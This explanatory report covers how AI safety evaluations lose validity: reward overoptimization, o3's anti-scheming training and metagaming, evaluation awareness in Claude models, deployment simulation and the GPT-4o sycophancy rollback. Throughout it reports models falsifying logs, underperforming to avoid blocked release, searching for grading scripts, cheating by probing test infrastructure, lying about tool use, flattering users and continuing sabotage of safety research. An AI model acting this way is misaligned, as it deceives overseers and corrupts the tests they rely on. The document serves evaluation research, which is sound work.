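Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 2 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. The formula for reinforcement learning has β log *d* in place of β*d*, so the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, instead of twice. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

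The studies of schools and job training could not establish whether validity drops suddenly or declines gradually. Gao and colleagues had an audit measure at every step, and in their experiment the decline was gradual. Moderately optimizing for the proxy score improved the answers, but the score was still rising when the answers began to get worse. A developer would therefore be right to train on such a score for a while, but could not tell from the score alone when to stop.

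Proxy reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A developer can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into *k* such rounds would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction. Contrary to their expectation, a language model five times as large did not overoptimize any faster, but they compared only two sizes.

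The gold score itself came from a model, not from people. Real people sometimes prefer answers that merely look good, which would add a further gap between the score and actual quality. The experiment did not cover that gap or the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, so it is best read as a study of how training can distort a measure when nobody is trying to game it.

### Training a model not to scheme

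By 2025, some models were writing in their reasoning, before answering, that they might be in a test. That year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the people it works for. They taught it to reason about written principles against such actions before acting. Covert actions became much rarer in tests.

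Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), said in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that alignment training of this kind also made the model at least twice as likely to state that it was being tested. The researchers had tried to prevent this early in the process, when they selected examples of good reasoning for the model to learn from, by throwing out every example that mentioned a test. Stated awareness still went up, even though the training run was short.

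The training could have increased the model's awareness of being tested and reduced its covert actions separately, so the researchers edited the model's reasoning to check whether the awareness affected the behavior. Covert behavior increased when they removed passages in which the model recognized a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts into reasoning that had not mentioned one. The changes were statistically clear but partial, and Hobbhahn suggests that removing the visible sentences may leave some unwritten awareness in place.

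Recognizing more tests can lower a model's score even if its behavior in each situation stays the same. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of trials when it does not recognize a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognizes a fifth of the tests, its score is 8.2%. If training raises that share to half, the score falls by a third, to 5.5%. Greater awareness alone could not push the score below 1%, so if it fell to 0.5%, the model must also have changed in some other way.

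### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware

Editing a model's written reasoning cannot affect any awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. Anthropic tried to affect this unwritten awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model that the company called its most aligned yet. Apollo also tested the model, and Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

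Anthropic's researchers first looked for features (patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a concept) that had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* names two of them, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Both became active when the model read a series of emails written to lure it into blackmail. The researchers then used activation steering to damp the chosen features while the model worked. Stated awareness of being tested dropped a great deal, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. The researchers ran the experiment on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and on longer conversations with an auditor.

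Hobbhahn pointed out, when showing Anthropic's results, that Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, also stated less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more. Part of the apparent progress between the two models may therefore have come from Sonnet 4.5 being better at recognizing tests.

It is hard to say how large a part recognizing the test plays. A feature for suspicious content probably does more than detect tests, and suppressing it might also make the model easier to trick, which would raise misbehavior for a different reason. In another experiment, researchers steered o3 along a contrast between "evaluation" and "deployment", and steering in either direction sometimes eliminated misbehavior. If the contrast had captured what the model was reacting to, opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

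There is also evidence that Sonnet 4.5 really was better. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even in parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to tell a test from real use. The effect of test awareness also seems to differ between models. Anthropic reported much more stated awareness in the later Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects".

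### Metagaming

The anti-scheming training targeted the behavior that the tests measured, so it may not be surprising that the model learned something about tests. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI later found that test awareness had also grown during a stage of training that included no such tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave alignment tests to saved versions of o3 from an early stage of training, when the model was rewarded for skill and had not yet had any safety training. The share of samples in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage, while it stayed at zero on tests of skill.

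They use the term "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised when the task itself does not mention this. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters could not have. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. One version of the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code. Hobbhahn says that it quite regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

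A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. It might obey a rule because a monitor could catch a violation, which would be a poor reason to obey in any of these settings. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. In a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, a model might correctly recognize that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. This is one reason why more metagaming may not lead to better scores. Over the part of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, metagaming rose, but misbehavior stayed about as common or increased in many of the alignment tests.

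In one test, metagaming climbed steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase there probably didn't come from the model writing more and therefore mentioning more things. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about grading, but when researchers asked it afterwards, it had not become much better at telling tests from real use.

Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being tested. In one test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a reversed version in which scoring below the threshold blocks release. Both versions tell the model that it is being tested, but reasoning about being tested increased during training only in the version that rewards doing badly. An economist would expect much the same of employees, who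 have little reason to study how a measure works if doing the job well already gets them what they want.

These results probably occur because training rewards whatever passes the grader, and reasoning about the grader often helps a model pass. If so, a developer could keep every safety test out of training and still get a model that reasons about how tests work.

### One drop with two explanations

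In one alignment test, Log Falsification, the model has to record measurements, finds that they exceed a permitted limit, and can avoid a penalty by recording false ones. Its instructions strongly emphasize a goal that the true figures would endanger. At the end of capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and metagamed in 54.9%. After safety training, the released o3 misbehaved in 0.7% and metagamed in 2.7%.

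Judged by the score alone, this is an enormous improvement, and it may be real. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, which would be positive learning and would leave it little cause to think about the grader. Or it may have learned that this sort of scenario rewards honest records, and also stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Then it might still falsify records in a situation that looked different, and the low score would be a result of perverse learning. The two percentages would fall together in either case, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was right.

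Meyer concedes that the causes of running down are often indistinguishable. That applies here even though the researchers had a second measure, the model's written reasoning. A second measure helps only if the pressure on the first has not changed it too. Koretz and colleagues could bring back a district's old school test because teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it. Nobody can be sure that o3's safety training did not change its written reasoning. The funding rate at Wells Fargo had a similar weakness once bonuses depended on it.

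Two other tests make both simple explanations less convincing. On an impossible coding task, where the model is tempted to claim that it finished the work, metagaming only fell from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of capability training and release. A model that had learned to hide such thoughts everywhere would presumably have hidden them there too. The model did not become better behaved everywhere either, because on the test in which high scores block release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehavior from 1.7% to 10.8%. At most, these results show that safety training had quite different effects in different situations, which a developer that ran only Log Falsification would have missed.

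If a model doesn't mention grading, that is only weak evidence that it isn't trying to cheat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in writing. The models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Training a model against a monitor, for example by penalizing the model whenever its reasoning mentions the grader, can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection while still doing what the monitor was meant to catch. Schoen and Nitishinskaya instead use the metagaming that models still write down to check other detection methods, which they hope will keep working if models stop writing it down.

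### One sentence about testing

In November 2026 a researcher who posts as peralice tried a much simpler intervention on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot experiment in which a model can take a forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated.

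| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The sentence made almost no difference to how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. The last column matters most for comparing the models. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without any mention of a test, so at least some of the improvement did not depend on the sentence. But an evaluator whose prompt happened to include it would have found more than twice as large an improvement as one whose prompt did not.

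The experiment was small, and peralice calls the results "very tentative" after only a couple of days' work. Because such measurements are expensive, the post covers only one environment and the one wording that had seemed most informative in earlier work. The honeypot was also obvious and unlike most of what the model would encounter in training. The post's original title described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice withdrew it after a reader's comment. Establishing how general the effect is would require testing more environments and several wordings.

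The effect also need not be calculated. An added line about measuring behavior tells the model that the person running the task presumably does not want shortcuts. An employee who reads "this is an audit" might follow the rules more carefully for the same reason. Either way, the 7% figure would mislead the developer about how the model acts for most users, who will not tell it that they are measuring its behavior.

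The same post warns that transcripts can make cheating look honest. In most environments of a benchmark that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs. When the automatic grader did report cheating, peralice at first suspected that the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded so honest. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on a separate programming task. It seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which cheated roughly three times as often on the benchmark. So the improvement may have been largest in the kind of cheating that honeypots are built to catch.

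Explicit prohibitions can also change the form of misconduct. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, the figure fell to 8.5%, so the instructions were clearly worth having. But four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. An evaluator who checked only for web searches would therefore have overestimated the instructions' effect, much as Bristol Eye Hospital looked better to anyone who counted only first appointments.

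### How much this says about organizations

The reward-model experiment is relevant to organizations because it shows that a measure can lose validity without deliberate gaming. The language model had no bonus to earn and could not have planned to fool the proxy, yet the proxy still lost validity under optimization pressure. Something similar could happen at an agency that copies whichever local practices score best. Practices that exploit the measure could spread along with the good ones, even if nobody intended to game it.

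Researchers can add or remove a model's knowledge of a test while leaving everything else alone. This is hard to do in an agency, where hospital managers, for example, always know about the four-hour rule. The results of these experiments agree, at least for some models, with the prediction from incentive theory that a measure loses more validity when those being measured know more about it. Knowledge can distort a score only if it affects decisions, though, and Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to it.

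These experiments cannot show how quickly a metric will lose validity inside an organization. The reward-model experiment measured decay against distance from the original model, which cannot be converted into years at a school district or months at an AI developer. The experiments also leave out the people who decide what to do with a score. Gao and colleagues recorded the gold score throughout and had nothing to lose if it fell, whereas the managers at Wells Fargo had a strategy to defend and a number that investors liked. A developer's staff fall somewhere between the two, and no experiment on a model alone can establish which they will resemble more.

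### Artificial settings

Most of these tests use invented situations, and many, like OpenAI's coding-deception tasks, are designed to provoke misbehavior. The 95.2% in Log Falsification therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would falsify records for a customer. The change after training may still be informative, but only if the training has a similar effect in ordinary work. This is a question of external validity, or whether a result holds outside the study's conditions. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, argues that models' awareness of being tested compromises evaluators' conclusions unless evaluators address it.

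Making tests more realistic is an obvious but difficult remedy. Hobbhahn says that building a test now includes a phase of convincing the model that it is not being tested. Models are also wrong about some facts, such as the current date, so they can mistake an accurate setting for a fake one. In one Apollo test involving the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, the model rejected any name for its successor except GPT-5, so the evaluators had to change the story.

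Google DeepMind researchers ran a more realistic test in *AutoHoney* by planting honeypots in four codebases that were in real use. They still supplied the motive, giving models a conflicting goal through their instructions or through material left in the code. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. Recognizing the test usually suppressed the scheming, but some models schemed even when they knew they were being tested. A low scheming rate is therefore hard to interpret if the model recognized the test, but scheming that continues despite this awareness is fairly strong evidence of a problem.

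Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed cases in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates are far lower than those in the alignment tests, but they come from different models, and most real requests contain little that suggests grading. The model showed no sign in any confirmed case that it had identified the conversation as real use. Some good behavior toward real users might therefore depend on the model inferring that it may be graded, and could disappear in a later model that is better at detecting when it is not.

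## Comparisons of test scores with behavior after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can count how often it misbehaves with real users and compare that with what the tests suggested, much as lenders compare predicted defaults with actual ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a comparison for four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The paper mainly evaluates a new forecasting method, but it also scores some of the tests that OpenAI already used to decide on launches.

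### How deployment simulation works

The new method, deployment simulation, reuses real conversations with the current model to predict how the next one will behave.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations. Cut each one off after a message from the user, which leaves a real opening that still needs a reply.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
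4. Have another model grade every reply for each tracked misbehavior, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

For GPT-5.4, for example, the graders found hateful content in about 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies. After release they found it in 39 of every 100,000 real ones.

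The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with users' identities removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of the other three models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI staff, programs that call the model directly and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chats best. They tracked 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the other nine included inventing facts, lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done.

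The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model over several turns. The same GPT-5 graders scored both the simulated and the real replies, so any deception they cannot detect would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Forecasting the direction of change

OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company uses them for system cards and launch decisions. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, and the four models give three changes from one release to the next, so there are 27 cases in which to check whether the test result moved in the same direction as the real rate.

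The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of these, and the simulation did so in twelve. The table lists the six that the Challenging Prompts missed.

| Behavior | Models | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulation's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0% to 0% | up (right) |
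| Extremism | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 2.0 to 0.8 | 0% to 0% | down (right) |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0% to 0% | up (right) |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% | down (right) |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 24.9 to 15.9 | 2.1% to 2.9% | down (right) |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 6.6% to 3.9% | down (wrong) |

The Challenging Prompts did badly, since a coin toss would get six or seven of the 13 cases right. But half of their misses came from the extremism test, which was saturated at zero for all four models, so it could not register a change in either direction. The models still produced extremist content, although the real rates are so low that the first jump may rest on only a few conversations. Without the extremism test, the Challenging Prompts were right in seven of ten cases.

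The simulation was right in five cases where the Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Two equally good methods would produce a split this lopsided about one time in 16, and three of the five cases involve the same saturated test. The advantage is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight.

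### Where the simulation failed

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This pattern is of limited help to a developer, who learns which behaviors changed a lot only after the release.

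Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviors are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation was more accurate about lying about tools, which it predicted would rise from 65 to about 198 per 100,000. The actual rate was 207, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed.

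To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations. Its rates of each behavior should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. The errors must therefore have come from the artificial setting, such as tools that did not respond as they would in ChatGPT, rather than from a change in what users were asking. With a perfectly faithful setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the setting but can do little about changes in users' habits.

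The researchers registered their predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favored their method. The original forecasts beat those derived from the Challenging Prompts in seven of nine categories, but a result at least that good would arise by chance about 13% of the time. For the final version that figure is 4.7%, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation.

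For the typical behavior, the rate in real use varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes the models' standing instructions while a model is in use, which may explain part of the variation. A valid test of the model alone could therefore still predict the rate in real use rather poorly.

### Rare failures and outside checks

Deployment simulation can find misbehavior that no existing test covers. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found it. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses its stress tests to look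 for rare dangers.

Simulation is also difficult when the model acts as an agent, because running an unreleased model on live systems would be unsafe. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the code at the time and a database of past tool responses, that share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Williams and colleagues then used the method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

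Outsiders do not have the private conversations needed to repeat these comparisons. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, models' replies to the openings of these conversations identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, so WildChat provides a usable but weak audit measure. It works much worse for the misbehavior most typical of agents, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other behaviors.

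Sheahan and Carroll also compared their WildChat results with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs among 11 models. This is odd because two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and many are quite trivial. One explanation is that models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that ordinary faults such as inventing facts may largely determine a model's overall Petri score too. If so, an overall alignment score could track a model's general quality quite well but give a developer little information about the rare, dangerous behavior it is meant to measure.

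### Tests that look like tests

Williams and colleagues also checked how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 its own earlier transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. For simulated conversations the figure was 5.12%, almost the same rate as for real ones. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations mislabeled as tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

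If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, it would look nearly perfect in tests this recognizable but behave well in only about one real conversation in 20. The experiment does not show that GPT-5.2 does this, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. In 26.8% of samples from a group of scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. The rate was 1.2% in tests of cheating and 0.018% in real traffic. Metagaming was also hundreds of times as common in these tests as in real use.

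The Challenging Prompts more likely forecast so badly because of how OpenAI chooses them than because of models recognizing them as tests. The prompts come from real users and were not among the tests in the detection experiment. OpenAI says that being recognizable is not a problem for its tests drawn from real traffic.

### Weak validity and decay

The Challenging Prompts had weak validity as forecasts between August 2025 and March 2026. This does not show that their validity declined, because there is no earlier period in which they did better. They predicted the correct direction for three of the five large changes at the first release, then for two of four at each of the next two. Including small changes, they were right in four, five and seven of the nine categories. These results show no sign of decline, but three releases in about seven months are too few to rule one out. To test for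 a decline, OpenAI would need to keep the same prompts and graders for years and compare the results with real use at each release.

A test built from old failures could still lose validity. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and a test is made from the kinds of prompt that led to it. The developer trains the next model on such prompts and removes three quarters of these failures. But the new model has other weaknesses, which produce 50 dangerous replies per 100,000 in other kinds of conversation. Failures on the test fall by 75%, even though the overall rate of dangerous replies rises from 40 to 60 per 100,000.

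The model really has improved on the old prompts, just as pupils learned the skills their school test covered. The test becomes less valid because it covers a shrinking share of models' failures. The developer can add each model's new failures to the test, but it finds them only after release, so the test will always be at least one model behind.

Luck makes the problem worse. If a model fails on a certain kind of prompt one time in ten, and the testers keep the prompts it failed, the same model will fail only about a tenth of them on a second try. A new model that is no better would then seem to have cut failures by 90%, unless the testers also rerun the old model.

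However, in its account of safety work on long-running models, OpenAI reports that it built tests from real incidents and that better performance on them led to safer behavior in production. This is consistent with the forecasting results, because tests based on past incidents can show what needs fixing even if they are poor predictors of how many incidents will occur in the future. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists both fixed tests and deployment simulation among the company's current measures.

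### Models that behave worse in tests

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acting as agents respond when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the safe decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in production. Most worries about evaluation awareness concern the opposite case, in which models behave better in tests than in real use. If this finding is right, these tests made the models look less safe than they were, much as the clearance rate made the Dutch police look worse.

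A gap like this could arise simply because testers tend to pick hard cases. If the warnings in production were clearer or the temptations weaker, models would do better there whether or not they recognized the tests. Hsu and Arnesen tried to match the situations by comparing decisions that depend on a similar distinction, but such a match is never perfect.

They also ran the tests again with different information, so their experiment does not depend on the match. Telling a model that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but models did substantially better when told the test's correct purpose and substantially worse when told a wrong one. The gaps between tests and production were also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong in their written reasoning. For example, an agent that thinks a task measures persistence might push past a restriction that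 it would respect if a customer had set the task.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its remarks about being tested indicated a test of its abilities rather than its safety. This is only a correlation, since requests that look like ability tests may also be less harmful. But it is a further reason not to treat evaluation awareness as a single quantity that is either high or low.

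In the honeypot experiment, adding one sentence about testing cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths, which seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. But the sentence also said the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", a strong hint about the test's purpose. The models may also differ, since according to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on being told it is in a test.

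If a model's behavior depends on what it infers a test is for, its score can rise without any change in production. Suppose a model makes the safe choice in 90% of tests whose purpose it guesses correctly and in 60% of the others. If it guesses wrong 40% of the time, it scores 78%. A later model that guesses wrong only 10% of the time would score 87%, even if it treated real users the same way. The developer would see an improvement, and the test would be more accurate in one sense, because the score would be closer to the model's behavior in production. But the same skill at guessing would help a deceptive model look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between test scores and behavior in production, which is the only way to find out whether it is growing or shrinking.

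### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's staff had to choose between good metrics and a vague warning from people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear to the company, which changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

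OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, the new version of the model did well on the company's own test questions, including those on the model's behavior. The small share of users who received it in a trial also seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

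OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, which it calls a vibe check. Some of these testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had not told the testers to look for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to weigh these impressions against positive figures. It gave more weight to the response of users in the trial and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

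The trial was a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial also judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would probably do well in it. The trial could not serve as an audit measure because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward.

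OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user ratings probably tracked quality while they were only a source of information. They appear to have become a worse guide once training rewarded good ratings, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for a measure that covers only part of the goal. However, OpenAI describes this as an early assessment, and each of the combined changes had looked beneficial when tested separately. The missing sycophancy test is a simpler failure, because there was no measure to lose validity.

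The case is only weak evidence that developers should trust their testers over their metrics, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. If somebody found each of them slightly off, the warning about this one contained little information, and the company would have had good reason to discount it. A developer could find out whether testers' impressions deserve that trust by recording them before every launch and comparing them later with what users experienced.

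OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track general progress than to block releases. OpenAI seems to have kept that part of its promise in September 2026, when it cited deception and overstepping as reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.1 had also done worse on two formal evaluations, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would block a launch because experienced testers felt uneasy about a model with good scores.

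## What developers publish and what their staff report

Much of the evidence on safety scores becomes public only because a developer chooses to publish it, as OpenAI did when it wrote about the vibe check on GPT-4o. But developers now publish system cards every few weeks, and reading them in sequence shows which tests still distinguish each model from the last. Anthropic's cards work well for this because they usually compare the new model with several older ones.

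### Tests that no longer separate models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes two tests as saturated or nearly so. In the first, a teammate gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool, and the model should read the documentation before running anything that could change a live system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. In the second, the model investigates a failing job from confusing evidence and should not take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to get every problem right. On a third test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all noticed every flaw that the testers had planted in data or code.

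All three tests are missing from the honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed on September 1. (Fable is the same model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards.) The section instead tests whether the model grades a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, and whether it discloses using an answer that someone left in the code. Anthropic does not say that saturation was the reason for the change. The second test is far from saturated, since Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers without disclosing it 70.1% of the time, but it has so few trials that several of the differences between models could be due to chance.

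High scores on the older tests meant less than the tests' names suggest, for reasons unrelated to how long the tests had been in use. Opus 5 scored almost perfectly on "Overconfidence", which tests whether a model checks commands, but Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The investigation test includes only problems where the right response is to take no action, so a model that never acted would get full marks. Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 on that test by being more hesitant, not more thorough.

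The table shows how much saturation varies across the tests in the two cards. The prompt-injection rows show results without the extra safeguards that Anthropic can switch on.

| Test | Result | Does it still rank the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating before acting | Opus 5 right every time | Not the best ones |
| Guessing passwords at a login screen | Every Claude model does it in 100% of trials | No |
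| Prompt injection, desktop use | Attacks succeed 0.07% of the time on Fable 5.1, 0.18% on Opus 5 and 2.5% on Fable 5 | Not the best two |
| Prompt injection, coding | Attacks succeed 19% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 91% on Opus 5 | Yes |
| Continuing to sabotage safety research | 0.1% for Opus 5, 13.6% for Mythos 5 | Yes |

Scores on the password test are at or near the worst possible. Anthropic built the test after finding that some of its training tasks showed the model a login screen, supplied no password and rewarded guessing. An audit then found that about half of Anthropic's computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic had checked new environments for such loopholes, but it used older models that were too weak to find some of them. A check can therefore become less valid as models improve, even if nobody games it.

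The coding row separates the models clearly, but Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 57% describes the product, not the new model itself. When the product's safeguards detect hacking content, they pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, which happened with about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

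The sabotage figures come from AISI, which starts a model partway through a transcript where it is already undermining safety research. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 trials. It might have behaved well because it recognized the test, since it was also the best at telling real deployment data from an imitation, with 95% accuracy against 88% for Mythos 5 and 86% for Opus 4.8. However, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 13.6% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 0.8%, even though they were about equally good at telling the data apart. Something other than the ability to recognize tests must explain most of the difference between those two models.

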